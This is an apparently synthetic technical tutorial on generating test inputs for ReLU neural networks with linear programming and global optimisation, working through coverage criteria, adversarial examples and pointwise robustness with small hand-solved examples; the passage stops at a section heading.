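# Generating test inputs for neural networks by linear programming and global optimisation under the L-infinity and L0 norms

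## The problem: finding the nearest input that switches a neuron or changes a label

Testing a neural network means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. For an image classifier, the inputs usually come from a labelled collection, and the tester counts the mistakes. Optimisation can also generate test inputs. The tester takes an input whose correct label is known (the *seed input*), picks a behaviour that the network does not show on that input, and uses a solver to search for the closest input that produces it. The behaviour can be internal, such as a particular neuron switching on, or a change in the label that the network assigns.

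The *nearest-input problem* is to find the closest input to a given one that switches a neuron or changes a label. The method depends heavily on how distance is measured. Under the L-infinity norm, distance is the largest change to any single input value, and linear programming, a mature and fast technique, can do much of the computation. A linear programme on its own doesn't suit the L0 norm, which counts the values that change, so the search uses global optimisation instead.

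### Why testers look near a known input

Random inputs are easy to generate, but they are bad at finding nearby inputs that change a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then computed a perturbation for each training image. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each misclassify every image. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. The misclassified images lie close to the originals but take up so little of the surrounding space that random noise almost never produces one.

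Random testing also does poorly at finding pairs of neighbouring inputs between which a network's values change sharply. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) scored each pair by the change in those values divided by the change in the input. Around one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. A directed search found a pair with a ratio of 10.38.

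A test needs both an input and a way to decide whether the network's output is correct, which software testers call an *oracle*. Because labelling every generated image by hand is expensive, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a proxy. It assumes that a new input within some distance b of a correctly labelled seed input should have the same label. This assumption is easy to believe when nobody can see the change, but becomes less plausible as the distance grows, so testers look for the *nearest* qualifying input. The right value of b depends on the problem.

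A generator that targets internal behaviour without minimising distance can lose this advantage. DeepXplore, an early tool, searches for inputs that switch on as many neurons as possible, but *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that this coverage criterion does not measure whether the new inputs stay close to the originals.

An *adversarial example* is an input that lies close to a correctly classified one but receives a different label. The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who found such inputs for every network they studied. They showed altered photographs of various subjects, all of which the image classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. For a tester, an adversarial example is a failed test, and finding such failures is the most direct reason to search for the nearest input that changes a label.

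### A ReLU network and its linear regions

A *feedforward network* passes numbers through a series of layers, with no loops. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before and adds a constant, its bias. Write u for this sum. The neuron then applies an activation function to produce the value v that it hands on. In a *ReLU network* the activation function is the rectified linear unit:

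v = max(0, u)

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. A neuron is *on* when u is zero or more, and *off* otherwise. The output layer applies no ReLU and has one neuron per label, whose value is that label's score. The network's *label* for an input is the one with the highest score.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and its hidden neurons compute

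u1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5, with v1 = max(0, u1)

u2 = x2 − x1, with v2 = max(0, u2)

There are two labels, A and B. Score A is always 1, and

score B = v1 + 7·v2

Suppose the seed is (0.6, 0.2) and its correct label is A. Then u1 = 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so neuron 1 is on and v1 = 0.3. Similarly, u2 = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so neuron 2 is off and v2 = 0. Score B is 0.3 + 7·0 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the network correctly assigns label A.

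The record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is the *activation pattern*; for the seed it is (on, off). Once the pattern is fixed, the ReLUs stop being a complication. Each one either copies its u or outputs zero, so every first-layer v is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The second layer takes weighted sums of these, which are again linear plus a constant, and so on to the output. The set of inputs that share one pattern is a *linear region*. The example network has four of them:

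| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs in the region | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x2 < x1 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ x1 | −6·x1 + 8·x2 − 0.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 < 0.5 and x2 ≥ x1 | 7·x2 − 7·x1 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 < 0.5 and x2 < x1 | 0 |

The seed is in the first row's region. Score B changes only a little as the inputs change there, but much more in the second row's region, where neuron 2 contributes with its weight of 7.

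The same holds at any depth. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern always form a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape with no dents, and that the network is linear on it. The paper also notes that two neighbouring patterns can produce the same linear function, in which case the network is linear on a larger area than either pattern's set. Treating each pattern's set as a separate linear region ignores this, but doesn't harm the methods that rely on it.

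This structure makes it possible to apply classical optimisation to neural networks. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, trace the connection to the rise of ReLU as the most common activation function. However, the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two neurons give at most 2² = 4 patterns. One of the smaller digit classifiers in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* has 152 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Many of these patterns will never occur for any input, but there are too many to check one by one.

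Testers therefore aim for less than covering every pattern. *Neuron coverage* is the share of hidden neurons that at least one input in the test suite switches on. In the example, a suite that holds only the seed has a neuron coverage of 50%, and adding a test that switches on neuron 2 would raise it to 100%. This is a weak measure of thoroughness because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a handful of ordinary training inputs can reach 100%. It is more useful for the nearest-input problem, where each neuron that is still off becomes a target for the next search.

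### The optimisation problem

Write s for the seed, x for the new input and d for the distance between them. The problem is then:

minimise d(x, s)

subject to: x meets the target, and every value of x lies in its legal range

The legal range is usually 0 to 1, since image pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. Without this condition, a solver may well return a pixel darker than black. Carlini and Wagner (2016) include the same bounds on the inputs when they state the problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, as do Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

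A *neuron target* requires the chosen neuron to switch from off to on, or from on to off. Neuron 2 in the example is off at the seed, so the condition is u2 ≥ 0, or x2 ≥ x1. A *label target* requires some label other than the seed's to score at least as high as all the rest, which in the example means v1 + 7·v2 ≥ 1. A tester can name the new label in advance or accept any label except the seed's. Accepting any label reduces to solving the problem once for each alternative label and keeping the closest answer.

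Reaching one target does not guarantee reaching the other. At (0.3, 0.35), neuron 2 is on, with u2 = 0.05, but score B is 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5 and the label stays A. At (0.9, 0.7), neuron 2 is still off, but score B is 1.1 and the label changes to B. So a test suite may switch every neuron without ever changing a label, and a search for label changes can succeed without switching every neuron.

The target condition makes the problem hard. The box is simple, and the distance is at least easy to compute. But "score B is at least 1" involves a different formula in each linear region. The inputs that meet the condition can be spread over several regions, and the nearest may lie across a boundary from the seed, where the seed's formula no longer applies.

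### Two ways to measure distance

The *L-infinity distance* between two inputs is the largest absolute change to any single value. The *L0 distance* is the number of values that differ, whatever the size of each change. (For colour images, one can count pixels or count the separate colour channels.)

Suppose a seed has the three values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The candidate (0.3, 0.4, 0.8) differs from it by 0.1 in every value, so its L-infinity distance is 0.1 and its L0 distance is 3. The candidate (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) differs only in the last value, by 0.8, so its L-infinity distance is 0.8 and its L0 distance is 1. The first candidate is therefore closer under L-infinity, and the second is closer under L0. On an image, the first kind of change is a faint alteration spread over the whole picture, while the second alters only a few pixels, which may stand out strongly.

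L0 is not strictly a norm, which is why *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) puts the word in quotation marks. A norm must double when every change doubles, but L0 is the number of changes, which stays the same.

For images with 256 brightness levels, the smallest possible L-infinity change is one level (1/255, or about 0.0039), and the smallest possible L0 change is one pixel. Research on adversarial examples, including work by Szegedy and colleagues, also commonly uses L2, the straight-line distance. L2 involves squares, so it cannot be expressed in a linear programme.

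A *linear programme* is the task of minimising a linear objective subject to linear equations and inequalities. Minimising the L-infinity distance fits this form. Two inequalities for each value, x − s ≤ q and s − x ≤ q, ensure that no value moves by more than q, and the objective is to minimise q. The conditions that define a linear region are also linear, as is the target inside that region. Solvers for linear programmes are fast, and they either return the best point that satisfies the constraints or establish that no such point exists.

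That guarantee applies only within the programme's constraints. A *global optimum* of the nearest-input problem is a qualifying input at least as close to the seed as any other in the legal range. For a *local optimum*, this need only hold among nearby inputs. If the programme confines x to one linear region, its solution is the closest qualifying input in that region, but another region may contain a closer one.

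The L0 norm counts how many input values change. This count stays the same however far a changed value moves, so it gives a search no slope to follow. The search must also choose which values to change, and a 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels but about 80 million sets of three. *Global optimisation* refers to methods that look for the global optimum in problems like this one, where following the slope downhill from the starting point can miss it.

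### Where the methods come from

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues set out to find the smallest perturbation, in L2 distance, that gives an image a chosen label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They judged the exact computation too hard in general and used an approximate search. In 2016, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, by Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, used L-infinity distance instead and made the problem tractable by solving a linear programme on the region around the seed input. In 2018, a group at Oxford and Liverpool, working partly with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, applied ideas from software testing and looked for inputs that switch individual neurons as well as inputs that change labels. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* used linear programmes to satisfy coverage criteria, and Ruan and colleagues built the tool L0-TRE to bound the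 smallest number of pixels that must be altered to change a label. DeepConcolic, the tool from *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, used both linear programming and global optimisation to add inputs to a test suite.

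## Switching a neuron with a linear programme under L-infinity

Neuron 2 of the example network is off at the seed (0.6, 0.2), so a test suite containing only the seed does not cover it. A linear programme can find the closest input that turns it on. Sun and colleagues introduced this linear programming encoding in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, and DeepConcolic reuses it.

The encoding used by Sun and colleagues fixes the activation pattern to the seed's and stops at the target neuron. Solving it takes much less computation than solving an encoding of the whole network in which every ReLU can be on or off. The whole-network problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. According to Sun and colleagues, the solvers available in 2018 could handle only a few hundred hidden neurons with the whole-network encoding.

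### Building the programme

The unknowns are the new input values x_i, the values u and v of each neuron in the programme, and the distance d. The weights and biases are constants because training has already set them.

For each neuron, the linear programme includes the equation that defines its u, which is already linear. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights across an image, also computes weighted sums, so it needs no special treatment.

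Fixing the activation pattern makes the ReLU steps linear too, so the tester runs the network on the seed and notes which neurons are on. The programme includes u ≥ 0 and v = u for each neuron that is on, and u ≤ 0 and v = 0 for each neuron that is off. Each pair of constraints describes one of the two straight parts of the ReLU's graph. The solver can therefore only consider inputs that leave these neurons in the same state as the seed does.

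The target neuron gets the opposite sign constraint: u ≥ 0 if it is off at the seed, and u ≤ 0 if it is on. All neurons in the layers before it keep their signs. Later layers have no influence on the target, so the programme leaves them out, along with the other neurons in the target's own layer. (A label target needs every layer.)

The remaining constraints concern the input. Each x_i must lie between 0 and 1, and for each seed value s_i

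x_i − s_i ≤ d and s_i − x_i ≤ d

Minimising d then minimises the L-infinity distance.

For neuron 2 the whole programme is:

minimise d

subject to:

u2 = x2 − x1

u2 ≥ 0

x1 − 0.6 ≤ d and 0.6 − x1 ≤ d

x2 − 0.2 ≤ d and 0.2 − x2 ≤ d

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

Neuron 2 is in the first hidden layer, so there are no earlier signs to fix, and the programme is small enough to solve by hand. Lowering x1 and raising x2 increases u2 fastest. If both move by d, u2 becomes (0.2 + d) − (0.6 − d) = 2d − 0.4, which reaches zero at d = 0.2. The closest input is therefore (0.4, 0.4). At this input, neuron 1 is still on, with u1 = 0.3, and score B is still 0.3, so the label remains A. The new test covers neuron 2 but isn't an adversarial example.

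Some image classifiers also contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small group of neurons. These layers are non-linear too, as *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) points out. The same remedy works for them. The linear programme sets the group's output equal to the value of the neuron that was largest at the seed, and includes an inequality for each of the others to keep it from becoming larger. Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces to choose between, so the method doesn't apply to them, as *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) confirms.

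### Replacing strict inequalities with a margin

At (0.4, 0.4), u2 is exactly zero. Neuron 2 counts as on but outputs zero, as it did when it was off. Switching it on therefore doesn't affect anything computed from its output, so this is a rather weak test.

Turning a neuron off requires u < 0. A problem with a strict inequality may have no closest solution, because for any input that satisfies it there can be another slightly nearer the boundary. Linear programming solvers therefore accept only ≤, ≥ and =. Both 2018 papers write the constraint as u < 0, so an implementer has to replace it with one that solvers accept.

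The usual replacement is a small margin. If the tester requires u2 ≥ 0.01, the solver returns (0.395, 0.405) at distance 0.205, and neuron 2 has a positive output. To turn a neuron off, the tester requires u ≤ −0.01. The margin should be larger than the solver's numerical tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶, because a solver may accept a point that violates a constraint by less than that. A larger margin makes the switch less sensitive to rounding but increases the distance.

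Neurons that only have to stay off usually don't need a margin. When u = 0, both branches of the ReLU give v = 0, so the later values are the same whichever branch the programme uses.

### Which distances fit a linear programme

A linear programme can also minimise L1, the sum of the absolute changes. It replaces the shared d with a separate d_i for each input value, with x_i − s_i ≤ d_i and s_i − x_i ≤ d_i, and the solver minimises the sum of the d_i. For neuron 2 the smallest sum is 0.4. Several inputs achieve it, including (0.4, 0.4), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6), so the solver might change one value or both.

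L2 contains squares, so it needs a quadratic programme instead, which good solvers can also handle with a different algorithm. L0 is harder to encode because the contribution of x_i jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as it differs from s_i, and linear inequalities on continuous variables can't represent that jump. Adding a variable restricted to 0 or 1 for each input value would represent it, but would also turn the linear programme into a *mixed-integer programme*, which is much harder to solve in general. Berthier and colleagues explain in their tutorial that DeepConcolic's linear programming engines work only with L-infinity.

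### A formula for the first hidden layer

For neurons in the first hidden layer, a short formula can often replace the solver. Suppose such a neuron has weights w_1 to w_n and value u at the seed. If no input value moves by more than d, the weighted sum can change by at most

d·|w_1| + d·|w_2| + … + d·|w_n|

It changes by exactly this much when all the input values with positive weights move by d in one direction and all those with negative weights move by d in the other. To switch the neuron, the sum has to travel from u to zero, a change of |u|. Setting the two equal gives

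distance = |u| / (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

Neuron 2 has u2 = −0.4 and weights −1 and 1, so the formula gives 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, as before. Neuron 1 has u1 = 0.3 and weights 1 and 1, so its boundary is 0.15 away, at (0.45, 0.05). If u must pass zero by some margin, the formula uses |u| plus that margin in place of |u|.

The formula also shows why a faint change can switch a neuron in an image classifier. Under L-infinity, all the pixels can change at once, so their small contributions add up. For example, if a neuron has 784 inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, the absolute values sum to 39.2. If u is −1 at the seed, changing every pixel by about 0.026, or between 6 and 7 brightness levels out of 255, is enough to switch the neuron.

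This assumes that every input value can move by the full distance without reaching a limit. At the seed (0.9, 0.1), neuron 1 has u1 = 0.5, and the formula gives a distance of 0.25, but that would require x2 = −0.15. Since x2 must stop at 0, x1 has to fall to 0.5, and the true distance is 0.4. Such limits often matter on MNIST because most pixels are black and can only get brighter. The formula then gives a lower bound, and the linear programme gives the exact distance because it includes the limits.

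In deeper layers, u is still a linear function of the inputs as long as the earlier neurons keep their signs. Applying the same formula to the combined weights may well give an input outside the seed's linear region, where those weights no longer hold.

### What an infeasible programme means

A linear programme is *infeasible* if no point satisfies all its constraints. What this tells the tester depends on the target's layer.

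If the target neuron is in the first hidden layer, the programme does not fix the signs of any other neurons. Its solution is therefore the closest legal input that switches the neuron by the required margin, and if the programme is infeasible, no such input exists. For example, a neuron that computes x1 + x2 − 3 can never switch on if neither input can exceed 1.

For a neuron in a deeper layer, the programme can be infeasible even when some input would switch the neuron on. Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with a neuron 3 that computes u3 = v2 − 0.1. Neuron 2 is off at the seed, so v2 = 0 and u3 = −0.1. The programme for switching neuron 3 on must hold neuron 2 off, which keeps u3 at −0.1 whatever the input, so the solver correctly reports that it is infeasible. Yet the input (0.3, 0.5) gives v2 = 0.2 and u3 = 0.1, which switches neuron 3 on. The solver's result rules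 out only inputs that share the seed's signs in the earlier layer.

The programme may have a solution if we start from another seed. At (0.3, 0.35) neuron 2 is already on, so the programme uses v2 = x2 − x1 and has a solution at (0.275, 0.375), which is 0.025 away. For each target, Sun and colleagues draw 40 correctly labelled images at random and try them as seeds in turn until one gives a programme with a solution. They describe the fixed pattern as a compromise for efficiency, because trying combinations of signs would take too much computation. If all 40 fail, the target remains uncovered, though some input may still reach it.

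In the 2019 version of the work, Sun and colleagues make the stronger claim that linear programming offers "a guarantee that an input pair is returned as long as one exists". As neuron 3 shows, this is true only if the pair starts from one of the seeds tried and its second input has the signs that the programme fixes. Similarly, even when the programme for a deeper neuron is feasible, a closer input may exist under another activation pattern.

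### Sign-sign coverage

Neuron coverage is easy to achieve, but tests that achieve it may expose no failures. Sun and colleagues reached almost 100% neuron coverage on ten MNIST classifiers, using 25 lightly altered images per classifier, and found no adversarial examples among those images.

For a more demanding criterion, Sun and colleagues adapted *modified condition/decision coverage* from avionics. It applies to program code in which several conditions together determine a decision, and it requires tests to show that each condition can independently affect the outcome. Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before as its conditions. For every neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next, *sign-sign coverage* requires two inputs between which i and j both change sign while all the other neurons in i's layer keep theirs.

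The programme takes the seed as one of the two inputs and solves for the other. It reverses the signs of i and j, and keeps the seed's signs for the other neurons in i's layer and all neurons in earlier layers. The programme can omit the other neurons in j's layer and all later layers.

The activation pattern that Sun and colleagues display for sign-sign coverage in the DeepConcolic paper fixes the layers before neuron i's layer but omits the other neurons in i's layer. The definition and the accompanying text both require those neurons to keep their signs. An implementation that copied the displayed pattern would not give a linear programme, because neuron j's weighted sum includes the value v of every neuron in i's layer and is linear only if all their signs are fixed.

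The encoding is stricter than the definition in another respect, because the definition places no conditions on layers before the one containing i. Two inputs can satisfy sign-sign coverage while differing in many signs in those layers, but the solver won't find such a pair.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* has a small network of its own that shows the programme at work. Its inputs a and b can take any real value. Three neurons in the first hidden layer, which can go by P, Q and R, compute

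p = 4a + b

q = −2b

r = b − a

A neuron T in the next layer computes

t = 2·max(0, p) − 7·max(0, q) + max(0, r)

Sun and colleagues show that the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair P and T. P and T are on at (0.1, 0), with p = 0.4 and t = 0.8, and off at (0, −1), while Q stays on and R stays off. The inputs are a distance of 1 apart, but Sun and colleagues chose them for easy arithmetic and note that their algorithms can find much better pairs.

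A linear programme that starts from (0.1, 0) does indeed find a much closer one. With P and R off and Q on, t reduces to −7q, which equals 14b. The constraints, before any margin, are then:

4a + b ≤ 0 (P off)

−2b ≥ 0 (Q on)

b − a ≤ 0 (R off)

14b ≤ 0 (T off)

The constraint on P determines the distance. If a and b both fall by d, p becomes 0.4 − 5d, which reaches zero at d = 0.08. With a margin of 0.01, d is 0.082 and the new input is (0.018, −0.082). There p = −0.01, q = 0.164, r = −0.1 and t = −1.148, as required. The two inputs in the new pair are about twelve times closer together than those in the original pair. The margin applies to R as well as to P and T, because sign-sign coverage requires u < 0 for a neuron that stays off.

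### Boundary coverage and other targets

A tester may also want *boundary coverage*, which requires one input that pushes a neuron's u above an upper bound h and another that pushes it below a lower bound l. These bounds are often the highest and lowest values u reached on the training data, so the new tests take the neuron outside that range. The programme needs one extra constraint, either u ≥ h or u ≤ l, with a margin. DeepConcolic targets whichever bound is closer to the value of u on the seed input.

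For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the earlier formula still applies, with the gap to the bound in place of |u|. If neuron 1 of the example had an upper bound of 0.9, the gap at the seed would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the distance would be 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. Without a margin, the programme returns (0.9, 0.5).

Sun and colleagues keep the seed's entire activation pattern for boundary coverage, which can make the linear programme infeasible unnecessarily. If the neuron is off at the seed, the pattern includes u < 0, which contradicts u ≥ h for any positive h. The tester can start from a seed where the neuron is on, or drop the neuron's own sign constraint. Dropping it is safe because u doesn't depend on the neuron's output v, and the programme doesn't need the later layers.

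More generally, any linear condition on the neurons' values can serve as a target. The original paper has three more criteria besides sign-sign coverage, all of which concern neurons in adjacent layers:

- In *distance-sign coverage*, a neuron switches although none of the neurons in the layer before it does.
- In *sign-value coverage*, a single neuron switches in one layer, and the value of a neuron in the next layer at least doubles.
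- In *distance-value coverage*, no neuron switches in the first of the two layers, but the value of a neuron in the next rises at least fivefold.

Requiring a value v to at least double is a linear constraint, even though it involves a ratio, because the value at the seed is a known number. The constraint is v ≥ 2 × that number. Sun and colleagues say they chose the factors 2 and 5 by experiment. In 2021, Berthier and colleagues extended the targets from single neurons to "hidden features", which combine the values of many neurons in a layer. They used only linear combinations so that they could still generate tests effectively.

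### How well it worked on MNIST

Sun and colleagues tried the method on ten fully connected MNIST classifiers with three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons each. All ten were at least 97% accurate. These are the sign-sign results for four of them, as Sun and colleagues reported them in 2019:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Sign-sign coverage | Test pairs that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
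| 67, 22, 63 | 99.7% | 18.9% |
| 59, 94, 56, 45 | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| 72, 61, 70, 77 | 99.4% | 7.1% |
| 65, 99, 87, 23, 31 | 98.4% | 7.1% |

On the same four networks, coverage under the other three criteria was at least 98.4%, and between 3.7% and 21.1% of the test pairs were adversarial. So in networks of this size, at least one of the 40 seeds nearly always led to a feasible programme.

Sun and colleagues deliberately chose a large value for b, the distance within which they assume the correct label stays the same, and then plotted the adversarial examples by distance. Some of the adversarial examples counted in the 18.9% may therefore involve changes that a person would easily notice.

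Random testing did far worse at finding failures. For each network, Sun and colleagues picked one image and drew 100,000 random inputs within 0.1 of it, but found adversarial examples for only one of the ten networks. The comparison isn't exact, because the linear programmes started from many images and could move further than 0.1 from them.

Neuron pairs in deeper layers were harder to cover, and Sun and colleagues recommend a larger pool of seeds for them. This is to be expected, because the encoding requires the new input to preserve more signs with each additional layer. Most of the adversarial examples, however, came from tests aimed at the middle layers.

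### Programme size and choice of solver

The programmes are small for linear programmes. Sun and colleagues measured the following sizes and average solving times for one network with five hidden layers, over 100 runs on a MacBook. Layer 1 is the input and layer 7 is the output.

| Layers of the neuron pair | Variables | Constraints | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 862 | 3,290 | 0.49 |
| 3 and 4 | 917 | 3,400 | 0.71 |
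| 4 and 5 | 991 | 3,548 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 6 | 1,089 | 3,744 | 0.82 |
| 6 and 7 | 1,164 | 3,894 | 0.94 |

In all of these counts, a programme with n input values and m neurons has n + m + 1 variables and 4n + 2m constraints. Each input value adds four constraints, two for the distance and two for the legal range, and each neuron adds two, one for its equation and one for its sign. One variable per neuron is enough because v is either a copy of u or zero. With m = 77, the formula gives the first row's 784 + 77 + 1 = 862 variables and 3,136 + 154 = 3,290 constraints. Even in the last row, 3,136 of the 3,894 constraints come from the 784 pixels, which helps to explain why going deeper takes so little extra computation.

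The number of programmes is a bigger problem than their size. The last network in the table of results has 17,762 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. Covering them all at 0.8 seconds each would take about four hours, even if the first seed worked every time. Sun and colleagues therefore tried pairing each neuron with only the ten neurons in the previous layer that have the largest absolute weights into it. For this network, that would cut the number of pairs to 2,400 and the time to about half an hour. Across their networks, coverage and the share of adversarial examples were comparable to those under the full criterion.

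Sun and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial solver, for their measurements. DeepConcolic calls its solver through PuLP, a Python library that works with several solvers, including the free GLPK and CBC. Berthier and colleagues report that the default solvers write each programme to a file and start a separate process to solve it, and that a solver with a direct Python interface, such as CPLEX, is significantly faster. Their example set-up stops the solver after ten minutes. A tester should record such a time-out separately from an infeasible result, because the programme may still have a solution.

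In 2018, Sun and colleagues reported that their method could handle networks with more than 10,000 hidden neurons, compared with a few hundred for solvers that encode the whole network. However, those solvers address a harder problem because they consider every activation pattern. By 2019, Sun and colleagues recommended linear programming only for small and medium-sized networks. For networks with millions of neurons, they used a gradient-based search, which scales better but can't show that a target is unreachable, even under a single activation pattern.

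## Changing the label with a linear programme

The test (0.4, 0.4) switches on neuron 2 of the example network, but the label stays A. A tester can look for a failure directly by searching for an input that changes the label. Bastani and colleagues showed in 2016 how to do this with a linear programme. They wanted to measure a network's robustness, but their programme also returns the input it finds, so it can generate tests.

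### Robustness as a distance

Bastani and colleagues define the *pointwise robustness* of a network at a seed as the L-infinity distance from the seed to the nearest input with a different label. If this distance is 0.1, changing every value by less than 0.1 cannot change the label.

They use two statistics for a whole network. Both depend on a limit ε on the size of the change, because a large enough change will alter any image's label and is little help in judging the network.

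- The *adversarial frequency* is the share of seeds whose pointwise robustness is at most ε.
- The *adversarial severity* is the average pointwise robustness of those seeds. A lower number is worse, because it means that smaller changes are enough.

Suppose four images have pointwise robustness 5, 12, 30 and 40, measured in brightness levels out of 255. With a limit of 20, the frequency is 50% and the severity is (5 + 12) / 2 = 8.5 levels. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, since a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time.

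### The exact constraints

Computing pointwise robustness exactly requires constraints that describe the network on every input. The weighted sums are equations already. For each ReLU, Bastani and colleagues write an either-or constraint:

(u < 0 and v = 0) or (u ≥ 0 and v = u)

The output constraints require a chosen rival label's score to be at least as high as every other label's. With ten labels, that takes nine inequalities. Bastani and colleagues prove that an input has the rival label exactly when some set of neuron values satisfies all these constraints. The pointwise robustness is then the smallest distance at which the constraints have a solution for at least one rival label.

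Linear programming needs a convex set of candidates, in which the straight line between any two candidates stays inside the set. An either-or constraint can make the set non-convex. For example, (−3, 1) and (1, −3) both satisfy "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", but their midpoint (−1, −1) does not. Every ReLU adds another either-or constraint.

### The convex restriction

Bastani and colleagues remove the choice by running the network on the seed and keeping whichever half of each either-or constraint the seed satisfies. They call the result a *convex restriction*. Like the programme for neuron targets, it sets u ≤ 0 and v = 0 for each neuron that is off at the seed, and u ≥ 0 and v = u for each neuron that is on. But a label depends on every layer, so every hidden neuron has to keep its state.

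The paper prints the either-or constraint correctly, but its formula for the restricted version swaps the two cases, setting v = u for neurons that are off and v = 0 for neurons that are on. Anyone who copies that formula will encode a different network. In the example, the swapped version gives v1 = 0 and v2 = −0.4 at the seed (0.6, 0.2), so score B comes out as −2.8 instead of 0.3. Mistakes like this are easy to catch by putting the seed into the equations and comparing the resulting scores with the network's own.

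With the correct constraints, the programme for changing the example's label from A to B is:

minimise d

subject to:

u1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5, u1 ≥ 0, v1 = u1

u2 = x2 − x1, u2 ≤ 0, v2 = 0

v1 + 7·v2 ≥ 1

x1 − 0.6 ≤ d and 0.6 − x1 ≤ d

x2 − 0.2 ≤ d and 0.2 − x2 ≤ d

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

Since v2 = 0, the condition on score B reduces to x1 + x2 − 0.5 ≥ 1, or x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. The seed's values add up to 0.8. If both rise by d, the sum becomes 0.8 + 2d, which reaches 1.5 at d = 0.35. The solution is therefore (0.95, 0.55). Neuron 1 is still on, with u1 = 1, and neuron 2 is still off, with u2 = −0.4, so the constraints hold. Score B now equals score A.

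A closer label change exists in the region where neuron 2 is on, but the constraint u2 ≤ 0 excludes it.

### Why the answer is an upper bound

Any solution of the programme is an actual input on which the network gives the rival label at least as high a score as any other, so the nearest label change can't be further from the seed than that solution. It may well be closer, because the programme covers only one linear region. The distance 0.35 is therefore an *upper bound* on the example's pointwise robustness at this seed.

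A convex *relaxation* instead enlarges the set of candidates until it is convex, so its minimum can be lower than the true minimum but never higher. Shrinking the set, as a restriction does, can only raise the minimum.

An infeasible programme provides no upper bound and, as with neuron targets, rules out only inputs in the seed's region.

Overestimating distances makes the adversarial frequency too low, because some seeds that belong under the limit appear to be above it. The severity can be wrong in either direction. In the example with four images, overestimating the distance 5 as 10 raises the severity from 8.5 to 11, while overestimating the distance 12 as 25 removes that image from the average and lowers the severity to 5. So when two methods give different results for a network, their frequencies are easier to compare than their severities.

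### Trying only the second-ranked label

A network with ten labels has nine possible alternatives to the current label, and each needs its own linear programme. To save time, Bastani and colleagues solve only for the label with the second-highest score at the seed.

The second-ranked label is a sensible guess because it has the smallest gap to close, but its score may rise slowly or not at all. Suppose the example had a third label, C, whose score is always 0.5. At the seed, C ranks second, ahead of B at 0.3. The programme for C is infeasible because C can never reach A's score of 1, while the programme for B still finds a label change at 0.35. A tester with time should therefore try every label. Trying only one can't give a smaller distance than trying them all, so the result is still an upper bound.

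### Adding constraints only when a solution violates them

Most of the constraints in a programme of this kind have no effect on its solution, but a solver still has to process all of them. Bastani and colleagues illustrate the convex restriction with a network of eight hidden neurons, and for the seed they show, six of the eight sign constraints do not narrow the region.

Their remedy is to add constraints lazily. They first solve the programme with only its equations, then check the solution against all the inequalities. They add the ones it violates, solve again, and repeat until it violates none. (An implementer should include the distance inequalities from the start, because otherwise nothing stops d from falling without limit.)

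The seed (0.9, 0.1) in the example network, which also has label A and the pattern (on, off), needs two rounds of solving. The tester first gives the solver only the equations, the distance inequalities and the target, and the solver returns (1.15, 0.35) at distance 0.25. This point violates x1 ≤ 1, so the tester adds that constraint. The solver then returns (1, 0.5) at distance 0.4. This point satisfies all the constraints, so the tester never has to add the sign constraints or the other three range limits.

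The final answer is the same as the full programme would give. Leaving constraints out can only lower the minimum, so if the solution of the smaller programme also satisfies the missing constraints, no other solution of the full programme can be closer. In the worst case, the process adds every constraint.

On an MNIST classifier, this cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. At those rates, the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set would take about four hours instead of about two weeks.

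### A score margin against rounding

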